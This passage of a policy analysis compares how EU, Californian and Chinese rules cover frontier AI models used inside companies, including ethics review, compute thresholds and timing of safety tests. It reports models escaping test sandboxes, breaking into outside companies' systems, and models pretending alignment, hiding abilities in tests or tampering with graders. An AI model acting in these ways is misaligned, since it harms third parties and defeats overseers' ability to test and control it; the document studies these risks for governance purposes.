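The EU and California both add up compute across the stages of training. The EU total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A model can therefore cross a compute threshold after its developer has started using it internally. If pre-training took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and California's law does not apply to the model. A second, equally large round of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law would apply.

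In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many were far below the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, relays a clarification that the totals include the later stages of training, so Anthropic counted operations roughly the way California does.

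The table shows the consequences for three imaginary models.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to pose systemic risk | A frontier model |

Many Claude models probably belong in the middle row, but "less than 10²⁶" also fits the top row, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. The disclosure therefore changes little for the EU, but it means that a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law.

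The developer can still be covered because of another model. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the line, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably went over 10²⁶. He is guessing from outside the company, but if he is right about even one of them, Anthropic is a frontier developer.

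The law does not cover every model a covered developer makes, because the duty to assess internal use applies to "its frontier models". If a company trains one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then finds a better method and trains a stronger one with 8 × 10²⁵, it must assess internal use of the older, weaker model but not of the new one. The company might still apply its safety policy to both, but the new model would then be covered because of the policy rather than the legal definition.

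The EU partly remedies this. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. The duties for a model on sale therefore also apply to an internal checkpoint that shares its pre-training, but not to a model from a new run.

Compute was always a stand-in for capability, and better training methods weaken the link between the two. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above the best model Anthropic had released. A regulator could not tell from those scores whether SB 53 covered the model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that companies set common limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that this loss does not reflect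 reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. SB 53 addresses the problem more slowly, by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

### Four cases

University researchers might use an isolated computer to train a small model that deceives its users, so that they can test a method of detecting deception. Article 2(6) exempts the model because they built it only for science. The American laws do not apply either, because no university is likely to reach 10²⁶ operations.

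The research exemption in Article 2(6) is harder to claim if researchers start from a model that a company released for general use, because nobody "specifically developed" that model for science. Pistillo thinks it might be enough that the researchers built the surrounding system for a scientific purpose, since the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", but leaves the question open. The EU text does not require the computer to be isolated, though isolation would help under the comparison with chemicals law. Under Recital 25, the researchers must still follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

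Using **a company model only to write training code** is research in the everyday sense, but its purpose is to build a product, so Article 2(6) does not exempt it. If engineers in the EU use the model, the system is in service for the company's own use. The company's best argument is then the exception for purely internal processes, which depends on whether the code that trains the next product is "essential" for providing it. The company could argue that it is not, because its engineers would otherwise write the code themselves. That argument gets weaker every year, and has little force at a company where AI writes most of the code. In California, a large developer must assess the risks of extensive internal use if the model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and daily reliance by engineers should count as extensive. The statute imposes no such duty for a model below that threshold.

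Article 2(8) appears to exempt work on a model whose safeguards have been removed for testing, if only testers use the model and only to see what it can do. But if the company made it from a model already on sale, the provider's duties throughout that earlier model's life should extend to the test.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, but a test that breaks out of its sandbox probably does not count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is an accident. Roughly this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards, according to 虎嗅网. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. In California, a frontier model is still a frontier model after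 its safeguards are removed, because removing them does not lower the compute total. It is less certain that a short test counts as "internal use".

Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. Pistillo describes a company that develops a system overseas, runs it there to speed up AI research, and sends the results to staff in the EU, who use them. Output includes content, recommendations and decisions, so on a literal reading, one recommendation emailed to an office in Dublin would be enough for the Act to apply.

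But this provision, too, applies to systems. It does not by itself make the underlying model count as placed on the Union market. Under Recital 97, the model would count only if the system were in service, which for internal use means use "in the Union". The company could fall within the Act's scope and still have almost no obligations under it, because a research assistant is not normally a high-risk system. SB 53 does not raise the same question about output, because its duty applies to the developer's internal use of the model.

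### How wide should the exemption be?

Scientists should be free to choose their questions, and a rule that applied from the first line of code would make them seek permission, or at least advice, before they knew whether an idea worked. Recital 25 gives this reason for exempting research, and it is a good one for universities. Kwon and Casper add that too narrow an exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A four-person laboratory, unlike a large company, cannot pay lawyers to decide whether a prototype is in service.

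The public also needs less legal protection from a model it never encounters. Pistillo suggests this may be why chemicals law is less strict about research under controlled conditions, where an accident should stay small.

Recent incidents have weakened the exposure argument. In September 2026 Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, Soares reported, and Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. None of the affected companies had agreed to take part in an experiment. The argument holds only where conditions really are controlled, and Japan's exclusion has the same weakness. People can also be exposed indirectly, through later models that an internal model helps to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see this happening.

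Academic freedom is a weak reason to exempt a frontier company, because its research mostly serves its products and its staff do not choose their topics as professors do. Small laboratories do not need a wide exemption for everyone either, because a compute threshold already spares them. For companies, the argument that the rules would burden research is stronger than it looks, since a duty to assess every checkpoint before anyone used it would slow down all research, including safety research. But that argument supports lighter duties for short, contained tests, not treating a model that thousands of employees rely on as an experiment.

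If research is exempt and internal use is not, a company also has a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as research, and it usually holds the only evidence of what a model was for. This is the best argument for California's approach of naming internal use and regulating by size, even though its size limit now misses some of the models it was meant to cover. The EU has a better threshold, but the scope of its rules is less certain. A legislator could combine the strengths of both by stating that the duties for models with systemic risk apply to internal use, and by keeping the research exemption in Article 2(6) for everyone else.

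## Ethics review before a project begins

In an ethics review, a committee examines a research plan and decides whether the work may start. Under the European and American duties for frontier developers, a company can begin training without this approval, as long as it assesses and manages the risks. Hospitals and universities have long used ethics reviews for experiments on people. China has extended them to AI, in companies as well as universities, with no general exemption for research like those in the EU AI Act.

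The main weakness of ethics review is that it happens before there is a model to test. The committee can judge the project's purpose, data and precautions, but not abilities that even the developer will discover only during training, so checks after approval matter as much as the approval.

### China's two sets of rules

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies signed the notice of trial measures on AI ethics review on March 20, 2026. The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the same date of issue in its copy of the Chinese text. Some accounts use April 2, when the ministry made the notice public, according to GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process*. Others use April 3, the date of the announcement in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures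 took effect on the day of issue, almost two weeks before the public could read them.

They build on general rules from 2023, which cover every field of science. When the South China Morning Post reported on those rules, it recalled the case of He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies and was sentenced to three years in prison in 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the full text as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Research on people or laboratory animals needs review. So does work that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to, for example, health or public order, and this includes much AI research.

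Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the ethics expert Wei Yiming, who sees the 2026 measures as extending and refining this framework. The 2023 rules still apply wherever the new text has no provision of its own, so a company needs both. For example, the 2026 measures do not expressly forbid a team to start without approval, but the 2023 rules make it a violation to carry out an activity without the required review.

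### From application to decision

Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee in line with the 2023 rules, which require one only if the organisation's research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Organisations without a suitable committee and researchers who do not belong to an organisation must use a service centre, an outside body that reviews projects under government supervision.

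A committee has at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and some members from other organisations. At least five must attend a review meeting, with the different kinds of expert represented. Under the 2023 rules, two-thirds of those present must support a decision.

The project's leader submits the application and so makes the first judgement about whether the project is risky enough to need review. The application includes a project plan covering staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, and the expected products and users. It also includes a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

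The committee then examines human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. For well-being, it considers whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. Fairness includes the choice of training data and measures against discrimination. For transparency, the committee checks whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks. Traceability requires logs that track data and models through every stage, which would also help investigators after an accident. Privacy covers how the team collects, stores and uses personal data.

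Controllability is the most relevant of the six to an unreleased frontier model. China's 2019 principles only encouraged developers to keep improving it, whereas a committee can now refuse a project that lacks it. The committee considers whether a model can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can control the model and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. These questions are sensible but fit a product better than an experiment. A sandbox test has no ordinary users, and the criteria do not mention models that deceive their developers or escape.

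Reading a project's plan is a poor way to find a technical flaw that the engineers have missed. If a committee had reviewed the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, it would have had little reason to reject the plan, which would presumably have described a closed sandbox. A member with experience of hacking tests might still have helped by asking who would notice an escape and how quickly they could shut the models down.

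The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting an application to approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and review it again. The full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the last option as "approval after modification". The Chinese text means a new review after revision, so a team that makes the changes still has to wait for the committee. The 2023 rules allowed both approval after modification and a new review after revision.

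An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Nobody can appeal a decision for being too lenient, but under the 2023 rules anyone may report a violation to the organisation or the authorities.

After approval, the project's leader must promptly report any change in the risks. The committee normally reviews the project again at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. Between reviews, the committee depends largely on what the leader reports, and a model with a schedule like GPT-4's could enter internal use and reach the market in that time.

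A simplified procedure needs only two members. It is available for projects no riskier than everyday life, for small changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-ups where little has changed. If the members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the case goes through the general procedure.

### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI development need a further review by outside experts:

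- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biological and medical research, such as clinical studies of invasive brain implants. Expert review of this AI work therefore predated the new measures by more than two years.

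It is unclear whether the list covers general-purpose language models. A popular chatbot can influence public opinion, but a search engine can too, and the list sets no threshold for number of users or training compute. An autonomous hacking model might count as a decision-making system, since the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". A model that writes training code inside a company does not clearly fit any of the three descriptions, although its mistakes could affect every later model.

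After its own committee gives preliminary approval, the organisation applies to the provincial authorities, or to a ministry if it is a central state enterprise or institution. The authorities appoint a panel with at least five respected specialists in the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot take part. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion is lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all its experts must agree on the result.

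The original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The panel in effect has a veto, because the 2023 rules forbid anyone to carry out a listed project that has not passed the expert stage. Follow-up reviews normally take place at least every six months, and a major change in the risks requires a new review by both the committee and the experts.

Some listed projects can skip the panel because other Chinese rules, such as those on generative AI services, already include an ethics check. The ministry's official explanation of the measures (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption probably helps public chatbots more than internal models, since the other rules mainly concern services.

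### A listed project from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company applies to develop an autonomous control system for a chemical plant. Its committee accepts the application on March 1, takes the full 30 days, and gives preliminary approval on March 31. The company applies for re-examination the same day, and the experts finish 30 days later, on April 30. If the committee confirms the result at once, work can start about 60 days after it accepted the application. The first follow-up review would normally be due by the end of October.

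The wait could easily be longer, because the committee can extend its deadline in complex cases, with no fixed maximum, and a demand for revisions means another review. The measures also set no deadline for accepting an application or for confirming the experts' result. In a public emergency, however, the first review of a listed project normally takes no more than 36 hours, and the 2023 rules set an overall target of 72 hours that includes the expert stage.

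### What changed after the draft

In August 2025, the ministry published a draft, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | AI organisations, as the 2023 rules require |
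| Risk assessment | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application |
| Matters examined | Five, without a separate item on privacy | Six, including privacy |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | A centre cannot do both for the same project |
| Penalties | Named only the law on scientific and technological progress | Also names laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

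*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the changes it identifies between the draft and final text as minor. It does not mention a change to the risk assessment that could matter more. For a model that finds flaws in software, the final text would let the developer describe engineers repairing their own systems and assess only the risks of that use. The draft would also have required the developer to assess what criminals could do with the model. A committee can still ask about misuse, but the applicant does not have to raise it.

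### Ethics boards outside China

Research ethics boards in most countries mainly protect people who take part in studies. In the United States, the Common Rule requires board approval for most federally funded research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information or biological samples they use. A study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot may therefore need approval. Training the chatbot on public text or testing whether it can break into a computer usually does not require approval. The rule mostly does not cover AI research that a company pays for itself.

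Even when an American board reviews an AI study, the Common Rule directs it not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. Those effects are often the main concern with a frontier model.

China's 2023 rules protect participants in a similar way, by having committees check recruitment, consent, compensation for injuries and the treatment of vulnerable groups. But a Chinese committee can also refuse a project because of what a model might do to people outside the research. This broader remit suits frontier AI better, though it is harder to apply consistently, because judging whether a future model will advance human well-being is much harder than checking whether a volunteer signed a consent form.

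### The record so far

There is little public evidence about how Chinese committees handle AI projects. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would start in regions with national AI pilot zones. The trials would include helping organisations set up committees, exploring service centres and carrying out reviews. Much of the system was evidently still missing more than two years after the general rules took effect. In August the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to Beijing News (2026).

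Other institutions are preparing more detailed guidance. AI Safety in China reported that two research institutes planned standards for risk assessments, committees and reviewers' skills. In November, a national society for science and technology ethics opened at Fudan University in Shanghai to work on norms, standards and training (Xinhua, *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation*, 2026).

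None of these announcements gives the number of AI projects that committees approved, changed or refused. The government should have some of this information, because organisations must register listed projects on a national platform and report on them by March 31 each year. Publishing the number of refusals would help, but publishing the changes that committees required would be more informative, because a low number of refusals could mean either that committees approve everything or that teams drop weak proposals before applying.

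### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that the developer reviews itself. The company sets up the committee, provides its staff and budget, and may employ most of its members. The rules require the company to let the committee work independently, and members with a conflict of interest must withdraw. These safeguards help, but a member who works for the company may still hesitate to block its most important project.

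Outside experts are a better answer, but the authorities appoint a panel only for listed projects. A service centre is also independent of the developer, but the developer chooses which centre to hire and might prefer a lenient one. The authorities supervise the centres, which should limit this problem if they compare different centres' decisions. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the measures also contain no penalties of their own. Punishment depends on other laws, and the 2023 rules make the organisation mainly responsible for investigating violations by its own staff.

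The usual complaint about requiring approval in advance is that it causes delay. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) cites Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who wants oversight to vary with risk and leave room for failure. The simplified procedure partly meets these aims. The measures also include a promise to help small companies with reviews. A 60-day wait is a serious delay for a small team with a short grant, though a modest one for a company that spends months training a model.

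For a frontier developer, the bigger problem is deciding what counts as one project, because the measures do not define how large a change must be before it needs a new review. If a committee approves a whole training programme at once, it causes little delay but has little control over individual experiments. Reviewing every new checkpoint would give it more control but make development very slow. A sensible compromise would be to approve the programme and require another review before specific steps, such as giving a model access to the internet or to the company's training systems.

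The criteria are also broad enough for political use. In its introduction to the draft, CSET wrote that committees must confirm that AI does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The draft itself refers to public order and social consciousness, terms that could support CSET's interpretation. It might require expert approval for a study of how chatbots change people's political views but not for building an agent to speed up AI research. Wei, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industrial and information technology sector, told Zhu that abstract principles should become measurable indicators. This could make decisions more predictable, but the panels would still not be independent of the government that appoints them.

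The lack of detail on loss of control is the most serious gap for frontier AI. The measures contain no capability thresholds and do not require tests for deception or attempts to avoid oversight, although a committee could already insist on such tests before it approves a plan. Chinese institutions recognise these risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, and a September issue covered a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control.

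When a committee approves a project, there is no model to test yet. Its power to suspend the project later partly makes up for this, because by then it can ask for test results. To suspend a project in time, the committee needs those results during training rather than at the next annual or six-monthly review. It could make regular reporting part of the approved plan, but the measures leave that to its judgement.

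## Safety evaluation during development

An ethics committee can suspend a project in time only if it gets test results during training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for testing that early because a test just before release comes too late to prevent theft of the model or harm from its internal use. METR also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it. The EU's code of practice and the largest developers' policies now call for some earlier testing, but developers still mostly choose when to test, and they judge the results themselves.

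### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

Tests of dangerous ability measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do harm. Testers usually run them on the helpful-only version. METR's comparison of company policies describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons. The company measured how much the model helped novices, tried to have it automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

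A high score on a capability test shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have written poor prompts or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities.

Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, such as whether it deceives its users or tampers with the program that grades it. Testers need the version that staff will work with, rather than the helpful-only version, and a situation realistic enough that the model does not recognise it as a test.

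A 2025 proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes how a team should respond to warning signs in testing, such as a model only pretending to share its developer's goals. The team would quickly look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning to an earlier point and try again. If the model kept failing in the same way, the team would change its plans. The company would release a model to its own researchers and the public only if it appeared well aligned, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. The procedure is sensible, but a team that retrains a model until it passes may end up with one that has learned to pass the tests without being well aligned. Keeping some tests back for the final version would reduce this risk.

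In safeguard tests, testers try to get past a model's refusals, filters and monitoring. A good result applies only to a model that has those protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improved. That pause protects the public but does not address a model that misbehaves on the company's own computers.

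Safety evaluation results have different implications before and after release. A model with dangerous abilities, good tendencies and weak filters may be acceptable for a small group of trusted staff but not for the public. If the model instead has excellent filters and bad tendencies, internal use could be more dangerous than public use, because the model has wider access to company systems.

### What the EU code requires

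The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which applies to signatories whose models pose systemic risk, provides for two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, including training, the developer runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points it sets in its safety framework. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a decision to give the model new users or tools. If the results are worrying, the developer carries out a deeper assessment.

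The second level is a full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before placing the model on the market. It always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer analyses each risk, partly through evaluations of the model's abilities and tendencies, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

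According to an annex, these evaluations should be scientifically sound, and testers should put in about as much effort as a realistic attacker would. Testers should also guard against a model hiding its abilities and examine how someone could get around or disable the safeguards. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the code gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. METR had roughly four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented access period among models of that time.

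To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory defines tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Without that last condition, a company could list only tiers its model had already reached and it had already dealt with, and it would have no threshold set in advance for a more capable model.

Under the code, a bad test result can stop a model's development, use or sale, because a signatory may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the signatory both defines the risk tiers and makes that judgement, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions while both complied with the code. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, a power no official has under the Seoul commitments.

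For a model that stays inside the company, the timing of the full assessment depends on what legally counts as placing the model on the market, which is unsettled. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an internal system can be enough, the full assessment is due before staff in the EU start to use it. On the narrower reading, a model that the company never sells might get only the lighter tests, at times the company chooses.

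### How three companies set their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the laboratory work through connected equipment without human help. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

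OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in the summer of 2026. In August, it disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company announced stronger security for its research environments and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

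On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the first version two days later. The release was consistent with the framework, which calls for stronger safeguards after a Critical result and forces a halt only if those safeguards are inadequate. The decision to release therefore depended on OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards.

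Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by each plausible route if no safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It also extended the company's safety reviews, which had applied to public launches, to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced research levels. In these reviews, the company must argue in writing that the remaining risk is manageable. Smaller internal trials do not need a review.

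Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each level of capability, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy on February 24, 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports. Anthropic still compares models with capability thresholds, as it did for Fable 5.1, but it has retreated from the promise to pause.

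In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Weeks later its chief executive announced that it would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described these measures as voluntary first steps. They are substantial, but outsiders could not have predicted them from the threshold, a drawback of a policy that relies on judgement after the threshold is met.

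| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025); rewrite under way in August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| What prompts a test | A planned release, a much more capable internal agent, or a major change in how people can use a model | Regular checks on whether a model is nearing a critical level | New models and periodic risk reports |
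| Condition for internal use | For Astra, an alignment test that could block it | A safety review for large-scale use at the advanced research levels | Since November 2026, a 14-day wait before research that improves future models |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies | Company leadership |

All the decision-makers in the last row work for the developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, is a partial check. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

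METR's comparison of twelve companies shows how much policies vary beyond these three. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting a release. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

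In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published companies' answers to questions about internal use, including how much safety testing each company required before staff could use a frontier model widely. OpenAI replied that a model at the Critical level, or one it expected to reach that level, would need additional safeguards during development. It said it had no such model and expected to update its framework before it had one.

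Ten months later, OpenAI had a Critical model, Astra. The company was still rewriting its framework on August 18, two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating, so it was revising its rules for Critical models while preparing to release the first one.

Other survey answers show that the companies' practices differed widely. One company had no formal risk management for internal use, and another required as much risk management effort for internal use as for an external release. One company completed outside safety tests before broad internal use, one completed only some of them by then, and one ran them afterwards. Two companies allowed only staff with a research need to use helpful-only models, and only for a limited time. One of them also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Another company chose none of the listed safeguards and described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous",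 a description that is impossible to check.

OpenAI's answer in 2025 was mostly about thresholds, so it revealed little about models that were strong but not yet Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes internal use as a separate stage between sandboxed research and public release, during which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. This is an improvement, because a model does not need exceptional hacking skills to sabotage the code it is writing.

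### When a tested model becomes a different model

A safety evaluation can become outdated when a company changes the model or its permissions. Suppose a team tests a model on Monday and fine-tunes it on the company's private code on Wednesday. On Friday, an engineer lets the model start training runs. Monday's test did not cover the fine-tuned model or its new permissions. Kwon and Casper see this as a general gap in the rules, because companies change their internal models continuously.

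Even perfect testing of each model version would miss some risks. When an internal model works with other AI systems and can change the code they depend on, the danger comes partly from the combination of systems, and testing one model on its own may not reveal it.

The rules and policies differ considerably on which changes require a new test. Under the EU code, a company that has signed must reassess a model when it has reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or a new kind of use can all give it such a reason. The company must finish the new assessment before it sells the changed model. But Kwon and Casper note that the company itself decides whether a change is "material".

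In California and New York, companies review their safety frameworks every year and summarise their assessments of internal use every quarter. Neither state's law defines which changes require new information between those updates. California's SB 53 does require a large developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed substantially, so the company's own test is at least on record. The proposed federal bill provides for annual updates to Congress but treats deployment as a single event, so there would be no obvious point at which to reassess a model that gradually takes on more work.

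Some older company policies used numbers to set when a model should be tested. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anyone with access to a company's records could check whether it had kept to these figures.

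Evaluation results also go out of date. A company that saves a checkpoint every 14 days would produce 13 of them in six months, and the last could be much stronger than the first. A trigger based on training compute would also miss new tools, because connecting a model to the training system uses no training compute. A better rule would require tests at fixed intervals and before the model receives any important new permission. The EU code allows a company to set its trigger points this way but does not require it.

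Amodei now wants Congress to require a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Developers would no longer choose when to do the assessment, but Congress would still have to define how different a checkpoint must be to count as "new".

### Wang's waiting period

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that staff be able to use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that depend on a model's memory, on very long tasks, or on many copies working together.

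Timing starts when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string computed from the exact weights, so it identifies the checkpoint without revealing the weights. The auditor can later ask for the hash of the model that staff are using and check when the developer filed it.

The rule applies to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt, so that the rule does not affect harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for one purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. A legislative or standards body would then confirm or cancel the permission.

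Training can continue while a checkpoint is being tested. Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint until the previous one had finished its tests, but rejected this because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. It would also let better training methods pile up unused, which could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed.

If a company saves and files a checkpoint every 14 days, and every checkpoint passes, a 10-day wait means that staff get each checkpoint when it is 10 days old and use it until the next one clears 14 days later, when it is 24 days old. With a 90-day wait, staff always use a model that is between 90 and 104 days old.

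| Wait | Age of the model in use | Newer checkpoints still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 to 24 days | None or one |
| 14 days | 14 to 28 days | One |
| 28 days | 28 to 42 days | Two |
| 60 days | 60 to 74 days | Four or five |
| 90 days | 90 to 104 days | Six or seven |

Even without a rule, staff would use models up to 14 days old, and the wait adds its own length to that age. If one checkpoint fails its test, staff keep the previous one even longer, until it is 38 days old under the 10-day rule. Under a 90-day wait, the safety team would have six or seven checkpoints to examine at once and might have to test some less thoroughly.

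The 28-day row corresponds to the 20 business days in the EU code. Wang's starting figure of ten days is much shorter, so if the code's estimate is about right, it is too short for a thorough evaluation of most severe risks. Ten days would still leave time for automated tests and a first look at the model's behaviour, which may be more than some checkpoints get now.

A waiting period also has problems that making it longer would not fix. A company could leave a checkpoint untouched for nine days and run a few weak tests on the tenth. An auditor also cannot tell from a list of hashes whether engineers are using a checkpoint that the company never filed. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI began during an evaluation, which shows that testing itself can be dangerous.

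### Anthropic's 14 days

Later in November 2026, Anthropic adopted a narrower wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei recommends that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

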